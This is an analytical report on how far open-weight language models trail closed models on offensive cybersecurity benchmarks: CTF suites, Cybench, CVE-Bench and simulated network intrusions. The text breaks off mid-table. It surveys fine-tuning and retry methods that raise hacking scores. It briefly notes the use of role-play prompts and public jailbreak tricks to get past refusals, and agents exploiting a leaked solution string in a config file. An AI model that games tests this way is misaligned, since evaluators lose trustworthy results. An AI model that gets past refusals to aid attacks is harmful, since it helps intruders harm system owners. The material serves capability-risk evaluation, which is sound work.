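Training a model for one kind of agent work can make it worse at another. Size alone does not explain the failure of SWE-agent-LM-7B in EnIGMA+. The 32-billion-parameter version could follow instructions, but its pooled score was 12.7 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the Qwen2.5 model that Zhuo and colleagues use as its baseline. On InterCode-CTF, it solved 31 tasks and the baseline solved 62.

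Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills in debugging and code completion don't transfer to security work, but their training results suggest a narrower explanation. After training on Cyber-Zero's records, SWE-agent-LM-7B rose from 0 to 16.7 percent and the larger version from 12.7 to 26.3 percent. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, trained on the same records, reached 16.8 and 27.9 percent. If the software models had lacked some ability that security work needs, they should have scored further below the ordinary models. More likely, they had become so used to one format that they couldn't work in another, and the new examples fixed this. Still, the software training gave them no advantage over the ordinary models, which is some evidence for Zhuo and colleagues' view.

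### Which closed models did they match?

According to the abstract of *Cyber-Zero*, its best model matches "proprietary systems like DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet". But DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, and the same researchers list it as one in the CTF-Dojo paper. It is impressive that a 32-billion-parameter model can match one with 671 billion, but matching DeepSeek-V3 doesn't show how far open-weight models are from closed ones.

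The table gives the CTF-Dojo paper's results for the strongest models as numbers of tasks:

| Model | Weights | InterCode-CTF, of 91 | NYU CTF Bench, of 192 | Cybench, of 40 | All, of 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 79 | 35 | 12 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 78 | 32 | 10 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 74 | 27 | 7 | 108 |
| Qwen3-32B, Cyber-Zero | open | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |
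| Qwen3-32B, CTF-Dojo | open | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 |

The trained Qwen3-32B tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper and faster model in Google's range at the time. It solved 12 fewer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so "matching" is generous. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested dates from October 2024, nine months before Cyber-Zero. The trained model was either 18 or 32 tasks behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The gap is uncertain because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pooled score is 39.0 percent in the CTF-Dojo paper and 43.3 percent in *Cyber-Zero*, a difference of 14 tasks on the same benchmarks in the same framework. Neither paper includes an explanation for the difference.

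By the summer of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer the best closed model. OpenAI had released o3 in April, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May. The comparison includes neither, although Zhuo and colleagues name o3 as an example of the models that open-weight models had failed to keep up with.

The trained models are clearly cheaper. Zhuo and colleagues report that the tasks the trained Qwen3-32B solved cost 59 cents in total, or about half a cent each, while those Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved cost $22.16, or about 18 cents each. These figures exclude failed runs and the cost of training.

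### What 36 dollars buys

Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo both depend on a stronger model and on human solutions. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far someone could improve an open-weight model without outside help in eight hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, at a price they put at under 36 dollars. Their reason is partly legal. A risk assessment of a model as released is of little use to regulators if anyone can improve the model cheaply afterwards, and SB-1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have covered some fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original.

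They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the framework that Shao and colleagues had built for NYU CTF Bench. They split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. With 20 turns and one attempt, the model solved 58 percent of the test tasks. They then tried five methods:

| Method | When the computing time goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, up to 10 | during the test | Clear gain, smaller with each extra attempt |
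| More turns, from 10 up to 30 | during the test | Clear gain, but repeated commands and a full context window limited it |
| The model rewrites its prompt after each failed attempt | during the test | Largest gain within the budget |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own 33 successful development runs | beforehand | Better than the untrained model at every number of attempts |
| The model redesigns the framework's workflow | beforehand | Found a better workflow, but scores varied widely between versions |

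The best result was at least 81 percent of the 36 test tasks solved, about eight tasks more than the baseline and a relative gain of more than 40 percent. The best result allowed several attempts per task and the baseline only one, so much of the gain comes from retrying. The useful finding is that rewriting the prompt after each failure did better than plain repetition, though it required one extra reply from the model per attempt.

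Wei and colleagues estimated Pass@k from 12 runs per task. If c of the 12 succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a success is

Pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) ÷ C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A task solved in 3 of 12 runs has a Pass@5 of 1 − 126/792, or 84 percent. This doesn't work for rewritten prompts, because each attempt there depends on the one before, so the researchers counted those successes directly.

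After fine-tuning on 33 runs for five passes over the data, the model did better on the test tasks than it had before fine-tuning. After ten passes, it scored higher on the development tasks than after five when it had one attempt, but lower when it had many, because its attempts had become too similar. Someone who plans to make many attempts may therefore want less training than someone who has only one.

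Wei and colleagues say that most of the gains available on a small budget need an environment the attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own machine. A login page that locks the account after a few failures allows one attempt at best. An attacker could still give the model more turns or improve it beforehand, but improving it beforehand requires development tasks and repeated test runs, which quickly use up a small budget.

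### OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking

Before releasing its open-weight model family, gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with strong expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars. The researchers trained the 120-billion-parameter version further on 264 CTF tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that succeeds more likely. They gave the model a terminal and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions.

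The final test used held-out professional-level tasks. Training appeared to raise the score slightly, but the result was within the confidence interval of the original model's score. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, which was four months old when gpt-oss came out. On five simulated networks, no model, including o3, solved anything without hints.

The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4 percent. Web search helped far more in *CTFusion*, but there the agent could find public solutions.

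Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successful runs by a forerunner of o3, the method closest to Zhuo and colleagues'. It produced no improvement, even when gpt-oss reworded the records of those runs in its own style. Having the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best one helped only a little. None of these extra methods added more than four points.

That left repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the Pass@k scores:

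Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much each further attempt adds. With α = 1 the attempts are independent, and a model with p = 10 percent needs 14 attempts to reach 75 percent. With α = 0.5, a hundred attempts give the same chance of success as ten independent ones, and the same model needs about 170. For gpt-oss on professional tasks, the fitted curve reaches 75 percent after 367 attempts, but this is an extrapolation, so the exact number means little. Hundreds of attempts would be feasible against a copy of some software in a private container but very conspicuous against a live system.

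These results differ greatly from those of Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. CTF-Dojo's 486 records came from 274 tasks, about as many as OpenAI used, and they added ten points to Qwen3-32B's pooled score. The best explanation is that Qwen3-32B had much more to learn about working in a framework than gpt-oss did. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues found that most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Removing refusals couldn't help because gpt-oss never refused a task in the cyber tests.

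The tests also differ in ways that make a small result for gpt-oss more likely. Of Zhuo and colleagues' 37 extra tasks, 15 were high-school problems, which Wallace and colleagues used for training and so couldn't use as a test. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release. But it published a method that others can repeat on the released model, and its argument did not depend on a null result, because its main standard was whether gpt-oss would exceed o3. Wallace and colleagues say they used a simple framework and that a more elaborate one might have brought out more capability.

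### Rewarding partial progress

Rewarding only captured flags works poorly for reinforcement learning on hard tasks. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) sample several attempts at the same task and reward each one relative to the others. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. If the scoring counts milestones instead, and four attempts reach 0, 1, 1 and 2 of them, the average is 1. Training then discourages the attempt that reached none and encourages the one that reached 2, even though none finished the task.

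*Mastermind* (2026) uses milestones of this kind from the CyberGym benchmark and leaves the model that carries out the work unchanged. A separate component collects records of that model's finished runs, and the training encourages varied strategies for the same task. Because the working model's parameters don't change, a closed model could in principle fill that role, and its users could train an open-weight model to direct it. This could weaken the advantage that open weights provide.

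### Training compared with a better framework

On InterCode-CTF, training added 16 to 18 points to Qwen3-32B's score. Turtayev and colleagues' new agent added about 42 points to GPT-4o's on nearly the same tasks, but the agent it replaced had much tighter limits than EnIGMA+, which Qwen3-32B was already using. When the frameworks are all reasonable, training seems to help more than changing the framework. On Cybench, none of the four frameworks changed a closed model's score by more than three tasks, even with three attempts, while Qwen3-32B solved five more tasks with one attempt after training on Cyber-Zero's records.

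With a small compute budget, however, fine-tuning may not be the better choice. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the only ones here that tried both approaches on one open-weight model, rewriting prompts and repeating attempts gained more than fine-tuning within eight GPU hours. They trained on 33 runs, far fewer than Zhuo and colleagues' 9,464. The two approaches can probably be combined, and Zhuo and colleagues found that extra attempts still helped after training. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained Qwen3-14B solved 7.7 percent of challenges with one attempt and 9.6 percent with two, while the untrained model went from 2.0 to 3.0 percent.

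Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison between open-weight and closed models. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B was trained on thousands of practice runs in the test framework's format, while Claude and Gemini were first shown the framework in the prompt. This comparison is fair for judging what an outsider could do with each model, since outsiders can't train Claude as they please. But it understates the closed models' lead in general ability. The xOffense results raise the same problem for penetration tests.

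## The gap on capture-the-flag tasks, 2023 to 2025

A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B came within 12 tasks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EnIGMA+, but by then Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nine months old and Anthropic had released stronger models. Tracking the gap over time requires studies that ran open-weight and closed models on the same tasks in the same framework. PentestGPT and the original InterCode-CTF agent, the best-known experiments of 2023, ran only closed models. The comparisons therefore begin in early 2024, with tests of models mostly released in 2023.

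### Early tests, in which open-weight models solved nothing

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had ten models try to hack sandboxed websites with 15 different vulnerabilities, without telling them which vulnerability to look for. Each model had five ten-minute attempts per vulnerability. GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 on one. The eight open-weight models, including Mixtral 8x7B and three sizes of Llama 2, succeeded on none.

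The test conditions differed slightly. All ten models ran through LangChain, a general library for building agents, but the two OpenAI models also used OpenAI's Assistants interface, which manages tool calls and the conversation history. Fang and colleagues picked the open-weight models because they ranked high on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat replies, but a good chat model may be poor at using tools.

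GPT-4's score depended heavily on the framework. The agent could consult six public documents on web hacking, and its prompt told it to be creative and to change strategy after a failure. When Fang and colleagues removed both, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73 to 13 percent, about the level of GPT-3.5. The 73-point gap was therefore measured in a framework that its developers had tuned for GPT-4.

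*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) calls earlier CTF work "toy" exercises and tests agents on publicly known flaws in real software. GPT-4 again strongly outperformed every other model. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives GPT-4's success rate as 87 percent when the agent received the public description of the flaw.

On NYU CTF Bench, the open-weight models Mixtral and Llama 3 also solved none of the 200 tasks, but they trailed GPT-4 by only 5 percentage points. Summed over the categories that Shao and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved 10 tasks at least once in five attempts, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each. The gap can't be larger than the closed model's score, so a very hard benchmark hides differences between models, as a very easy one does.

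How the models failed is more informative than their scores. GPT-4 gave up in 38 percent of its failed runs, ran out of turns in 25 percent and submitted a wrong answer in another 25 percent. Mixtral and Llama 3 failed with a wrong answer every time. A model that got stuck while working on a task would sometimes run out of turns, so these two were probably not working through the tasks at all. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) attributes Mixtral's result to its lack of function calling, the built-in ability to issue tool commands in a fixed format. If that is right, Mixtral's score of zero reflects the translation layer that Shao and colleagues had to build as much as the model's hacking skill.

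Some published figures from this period can't be used as evidence about the gap. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* also mentions that Google's closed Gemini Ultra 1.0 only marginally outperformed the open-weight Lemur-70B-Chat on InterCode-CTF, but Google DeepMind's team used only 81 of the 100 tasks, and changing the task set or framework can easily move a score by more than a marginal lead. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists GPT-4o's 73 percent as the best result on 3CB, a set of 15 hacking tasks, but the gap can't be calculated from the best result alone.

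### One Cybench experiment, three different gaps

By the summer of 2024 open-weight models were solving some professional tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on Cybench beside five closed models, with the same agent and one attempt per task. They scored each model without guidance and then again with the subtasks as guidance:

| Model | Weights | Flags without guidance, of 40 | Flags with subtasks, of 40 | Subtasks answered correctly (%) |
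|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 7 | 6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 5 | 7 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 4 | 5 | 36.8 |
| o1-preview | closed | 4 | 4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 3 | 2 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3 | 6 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 3 | 2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 2 | 3 | 8.2 |

Without guidance, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by four tasks, or 10 percentage points. With subtasks, the lead was one task. Measured by the share of subtasks answered, it was 26 percentage points.

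The subtask questions direct a model to the right file and fault, and each allows up to five turns, compared with 15 for a whole task without guidance. With guidance, Llama 3.1 405B doubled its score, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer task. Llama may have struggled to find an approach and done better once the questions supplied one. But it still answered fewer than half as many subtasks as o1-preview, so its six flags may be partly luck. The subtask percentages show the widest gap of the three measures, and should be the least noisy because they draw on several answers per task.

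Without guidance, the best closed models solved only slightly harder tasks than the open-weight models. Llama and Mixtral solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 9 minutes, and the limit for the four best closed models was 11 minutes. With the subtasks, both Llama models solved an 11-minute task and GPT-4o solved a 52-minute one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model, tied with Llama 3.1 405B without guidance and did worse on the other two measures.

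### EnIGMA+ in 2025, and the effect of a ceiling

The CTF-Dojo paper has the broadest comparison of 2025 in one framework. Zhuo and colleagues ran every model in EnIGMA+. The best open-weight model without extra security training was the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which scored 82.5 percent on InterCode-CTF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model in the paper, scored 86.8 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 27.5 percent on Cybench and 6.2 percent on NYU CTF Bench, while Claude scored 30.0 and 18.2 percent.

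The gap on InterCode-CTF looks nearly closed partly because scores are already close to the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 failed 16 of the 91 tasks, so even a perfect model would have led it by less than 18 percentage points. The highest achievable score may be below 91. Turtayev and colleagues judged only 85 tasks solvable, so at least six of these 91 are tasks they had excluded, although Zhuo and colleagues repaired some of the broken ones. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school tasks because they are too easy to provide a meaningful signal, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

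The ceiling is only part of the explanation. On NYU CTF Bench, Claude's odds of solving a task were 3.3 times DeepSeek's. With the same advantage on InterCode-CTF, Claude would have solved about 85 of the 91 tasks, but it solved 79. DeepSeek-V3 had probably also caught up somewhat on school-level tasks.

Cybench has no ceiling problem, since the best score on it is 30 percent. The gap was one task out of 40, 12 against 11. With so few tasks, each model's score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true gap could be zero or well over 10 points. On NYU CTF Bench, the gap was 23 of 192 tasks, which is unlikely to be the result of a ceiling or chance.

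The pooled gap is 8.7 points using the CTF-Dojo paper's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (39.0 percent) and 13 points using *Cyber-Zero*'s (43.3 percent). The papers report different numbers of runs per task for Pass@1 (three in CTF-Dojo, one in *Cyber-Zero*), but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same score of 37.2 percent.

Newer open-weight models did not always do better than older ones. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, both from the summer of 2025, had pooled scores of 25.1 and 24.5 percent, about five percentage points below the older DeepSeek-V3.

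The largest same-framework comparison is on the 658 practice tasks of CTF-Dojo itself, and it shows where the gap lies. These are the results without solution hints:

| Category | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 21 | 61.9 | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 47.1 | 36.5 | 10.6 |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 41.5 | 34.1 | 7.4 |
| Cryptography | 228 | 41.2 | 37.1 | 4.1 |
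| Binary exploitation | 163 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
| Forensics | 38 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 1.1 |
| All | 658 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 5.8 |

The web gap is the most striking, but it amounts to six tasks. The small gap in binary exploitation is probably a floor effect, since both models failed more than 85 percent of those tasks. The overall gap of 5.8 points is about twice its standard error, so it is likely real, but it is half the gap on NYU CTF Bench. Using only one of the two collections would have given a rather different impression of DeepSeek-V3.

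### DeepSeek against American models

That comparison did not include the strongest closed model of mid-2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included stronger closed models when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the test compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the Cybench scores as 40 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 74 percent for GPT-5.

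That difference of about 34 points is a gap between DeepSeek and the best American model. It overstates the gap between open-weight and closed models, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. The standards agency NIST, to which CAISI belongs, later published the scores with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CVE-Bench, the second test in the table, uses publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software:

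| Model | Weights | Released | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | May 2025 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | open | August 2025 | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | November 2025 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | August 2025 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open | May 2025 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | January 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

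On Cybench, GPT-5 scored highest, 24 points above the best open-weight model, gpt-oss. gpt-oss came second, 2.6 points above Claude Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, the two closed models had nearly the same score, and both scored far higher than every open-weight model.

CAISI has also reported that its copy of Cybench accidentally exposed a solution string, which agents found in a configuration file they could open. A leak like that helps whichever models search their surroundings most thoroughly, so it could have widened or narrowed the gap.

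### The gaps side by side

The table lists the same-framework comparisons in order of publication, leaving out models with extra security training. The last column is the best closed model's odds of solving a task divided by those of the best open-weight model.

| Study | Test | Attempts | Best closed (%) | Best open-weight (%) | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, February 2024 | 15 website weaknesses | 5 | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 | undefined |
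| Shao and colleagues, June 2024 | NYU CTF Bench | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | undefined |
| Zhang and colleagues, August 2024 | Cybench | 1 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Muzsai and colleagues, December 2024 | picoCTF and OverTheWire | 1 | 36.5 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, August 2025 | InterCode-CTF | 1 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| the same | NYU CTF Bench | 1 | 18.2 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
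| the same | Cybench | 1 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Cybench | not stated | 73.5 | 49.5 | 24.0 | 2.8 |
| the same | CVE-Bench | not stated | 66.7 | 42.2 | 24.5 | 2.7 |

The gaps in points follow no trend. On NYU CTF Bench, open-weight models went from solving no tasks to solving 12, but the gap more than doubled because closed models improved faster. The two Cybench results from 2025 were published within weeks of each other but differ by more than 20 points, mostly because they used different closed models.

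The ratio of odds on Cybench is steadier across studies that included the strongest closed models of their time. It was 2.6 in August 2024 and 2.8 in September 2025, so the best open-weight model was about as far behind as a year earlier, although both open-weight and closed models had improved greatly. This comparison is rough because the 2024 ratio depends on only four tasks.

### From points to months

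A gap in points mixes two things, how late open-weight models arrive at a given score and how fast the closed models are moving. If the best closed score rises by v points a month, and open-weight models reach each score L months later, the gap is

Gap = v × L

If closed models gain 3 points a month (v = 3) and open-weight models trail by 8 months (L = 8), the gap is 24 points. If closed models speed up to 8 points a month and the lag falls to 5 months, the gap grows to 40 points, even though open-weight models match closed models' earlier scores sooner. When scores level off at a ceiling, v is zero and so is the gap, whatever the lag.

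*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts open-weight models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Two open-weight models released in 2026 were 4 and 5 months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 such tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared average success rates. A data analyst might manage the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest are for people with ten or more years in security.

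Here is the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Anthropic released the model in February 2026. On AISI's tasks it was among the strongest models of that month, together with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.
2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the earlier of the two open-weight models, came out in the spring. Its score was comparable to that of the older Claude Opus 4.5, so it does not count as a match.
3. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.
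4. From February to June is four months.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the match is DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later.

Both lags could be too long, because AISI published results for only two open-weight models from 2026. If another had matched Opus 4.6 in May, the lag would be three months. The lags could also be too short, because AISI accepted a "comparable" score as a match. While closed models improve quickly, allowing a difference of a few points can shorten the measured lag by weeks.

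In the US, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. It combined several benchmarks on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so an advantage counts the same on an easy benchmark as on a hard one. The ratio of 2.8 on Cybench in September 2025 would be about 180 points on that scale. The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly solid because two government bodies reached the same conclusion using different tasks.

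The 2025 figure of 6 to 10 months comes from AISI's internal tests, and the published evidence supports it only loosely. No open-weight model that the CTF-Dojo paper tested in EnIGMA+ matched the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even after training, so the lag behind that model was at least ten months by August 2025. DeepSeek's progress on Cybench suggests a similar lag. Its score rose from 16.7 to 40.0 percent between January and August 2025, or 3.3 points a month. At that rate, gpt-oss's deficit of 24 points would take seven months to close, and DeepSeek V3.1's would take ten. However, the rate was not steady, since Kimi K2 Thinking still scored 40.0 percent three months later.

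The lag can be much shorter on a single benchmark. gpt-oss matched Claude Opus 4 on Cybench after three months, but no open-weight model in CAISI's tests had matched Opus 4 on CVE-Bench after six. In its model card, OpenAI describes a version of gpt-oss that it fine-tuned for hacking as comparable to its own o3, then four months old, although Wallace and colleagues report that every version scored below o3. So the lag probably shrank between 2025 and 2026, but the size of the change is uncertain because the lag varies just as much between benchmarks.

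The exact lag is also known only for closed models that an open-weight model has already matched. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and GLM-5.2 did not match them. By July the lag behind those two was at least three months and still growing. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat these jumps as quickly.

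On the CTF tasks that CAISI calls CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent and GPT-5.5, which is two months newer, solved 71 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 32 percent, 39 points behind GPT-5.5, although it was only five months behind Opus 4.5 on AISI's tasks. For the lag to have stayed at five months, an open-weight model would have needed to match GPT-5.5 by September 2026.

### Whether open-weight models get a fair test

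AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full abilities and says that its setup probably underestimates them slightly. The underestimate may be slight for the strongest models, since OpenAI's costly attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking hardly raised its score, and models that already work well as agents seem to have little ability left to uncover. It can be much larger for weaker models. The extra training in *Cyber-Zero* added 11 points to Qwen3-32B's pooled score.

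Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on a defensive benchmark. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B has its reasoning mode off by default. Turning it on raised the model's score from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a smaller Gemma model gained about as much. Keeping the default would have overstated both models' gap with closed models.

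Closed models also get special treatment. Zhang and colleagues limited replies on Cybench to 2,000 tokens but allowed o1-preview 32,768 because it often returned nothing under the lower limit. The adjustment was reasonable, since an empty reply doesn't measure hacking skill, but an open-weight model with a similar problem would need someone to notice and correct it too.

Refusals have mostly lowered closed models' scores. On Cybench only two Claude models refused, so the closed models' true lead may have been a little larger than 10 points. Shao and colleagues saw no refusals. In AISI's tests the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse engineering, but a few retries got around this.

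Researchers remove refusals to measure skill, but criminals have to deal with them. TechRepublic reported that in CAISI's 2025 tests, which used publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100 percent of harmful requests and American models with 5 to 12 percent. Those requests concerned things like phishing and malware, and the tests did not measure hacking skill. Still, for someone with bad intentions, the gap in practice could be smaller than the measured one.

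### How a turn limit changes the ranking

Garg and colleagues at the security firm Averlon give the clearest evidence on message limits. In their benchmark, CTI-REALM, the agent reads a report about an attack, searches logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. The published version allows 70 messages per task. A model that runs out scores zero for the whole task, even for stages it had completed.

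DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, ran out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks and scored 0.51. With a limit of 250 messages, it finished every task and scored 0.62. If it did equally well on the other 38 tasks both times, its average on the 12 unfinished tasks rose from zero to about 0.46 once it could complete them. Those 12 would still be harder than average for the model.

Raising the message limit from 70 to 300 also changed the leader. At 70 messages, the open-weight Kimi K3 was first, 0.010 ahead of the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead well within the margin of error. At 300, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash led with 0.74, while Kimi K3 scored 0.72 and the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4.6, scored 0.71.

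GLM-5.3-flash's lead is fragile, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.74 comes from a run with a limit of 150 messages in which they repeated only the two tasks that had hit the limit. A complete run at 300 scored 0.703, which would have put the model third. Repeating only the failed tasks also lets the model start over, and it may take a luckier route. In one test, GLM-5.3-flash ran past 250 messages on two tasks, but when it retried them with a limit of 500, it finished in 91 and 60. The second would have fit under the original limit of 70.

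They therefore claim only that the best open-weight and closed models are level on this benchmark. Writing detection rules is different from breaking into systems, so the result doesn't show that the gap on CTF tasks has closed. But the effect of turn limits carries over, because a CTF agent that runs out of turns also scores zero, and Cybench's 15 turns and EnIGMA+'s 40 are tighter limits than CTI-REALM's 70 messages. These limits most hurt models that take many small steps, whether open-weight or closed.

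AISI partly checked for this effect. When it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. A tight limit is therefore unlikely to explain the lags of 4 and 5 months.

A fixed budget would favor open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, an attempt cost AISI $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as about 45 DeepSeek attempts. If DeepSeek had a 5 percent chance of solving some harder task and its attempts were independent, 45 attempts would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If the attempts were so similar that 45 were worth only seven independent ones, that chance would be 30 percent. The saving was much smaller with GLM-5.2, the stronger open-weight model, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17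 for Opus 4.6.

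## The gap on simulated network intrusions

AISI measured the lags of 4 and 5 months on separate tasks, so a model that fails one can still solve the next. An intrusion into a company's network is a chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as an example. The attackers broke into two web servers through a published flaw, found plain-text passwords on one of them, used the passwords to get into database servers and copied data from 48 databases. An agent that overlooked the passwords would have stopped there, even if it was good at copying data.

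A chain of attack steps can turn a small difference between models into a large one. If two models can each do 31 of the 32 steps, but one can't do step 12 and the other can't do step 30, both would score 97 percent on the steps as separate tasks. In a chain, the first would complete 11 steps and the second 29.

The agent also has to remember more. A password found on one machine may be useful only on another, many commands later. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs, a command-line agent using Claude Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and built up a history of 54,000 tokens. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Few models finish a long chain of steps, so researchers often give partial credit for the steps completed.

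### Early trials with Llama

The 2024 tests covered only parts of such a chain. In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) studied what an attacker does after breaking in. They set up 14 tasks on a small simulated company network, from writing a file on a compromised computer to a mock ransomware attack. GPT-4 completed all 14 at temperature zero. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 completed none in either its 7-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version.

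Refusals don't explain this result, because Xu and colleagues used a role-play prompt that got every model to answer all ten of their test questions about attacks. The Llama models knew too little about the attack tools and didn't keep to the reply format. The larger one kept sending a Windows command to a program that didn't accept it, even after the prompt told it to switch programs.

GPT-4 also had help from AutoAttacker, which stores commands that worked on easy tasks and retrieves them for harder ones. When the ransomware task stated only a general goal, GPT-4 succeeded in three of three runs with this store and in none of three without it. Detailed instructions were as effective as the store. The 100-point gap therefore mostly measures whether a model can carry out steps that someone has already worked out.

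In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta had its own Llama 3 70B and 405B models attack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, without human help. In 85 runs, the models found the server's open ports and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

Wan and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning, planning prompts or a more elaborate framework, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker might get further. The framework may well have been the problem. Singer and colleagues later ran the CyberSecEval 3 agent on ten simulated networks with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed models, and it reached its goal in none of them. Those networks were harder than Meta's single server, but a framework in which much stronger models also fail can't show how far behind Llama 3 was.

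Llama 3 had some success on a narrower task. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, built a set of Linux machines with one vulnerability each. The agent starts as an ordinary user and has to gain administrator rights, which is called privilege escalation. A revised version of the paper includes Llama 3:

| Tester | Machines solved (%), depending on settings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (closed) | 33–83 |
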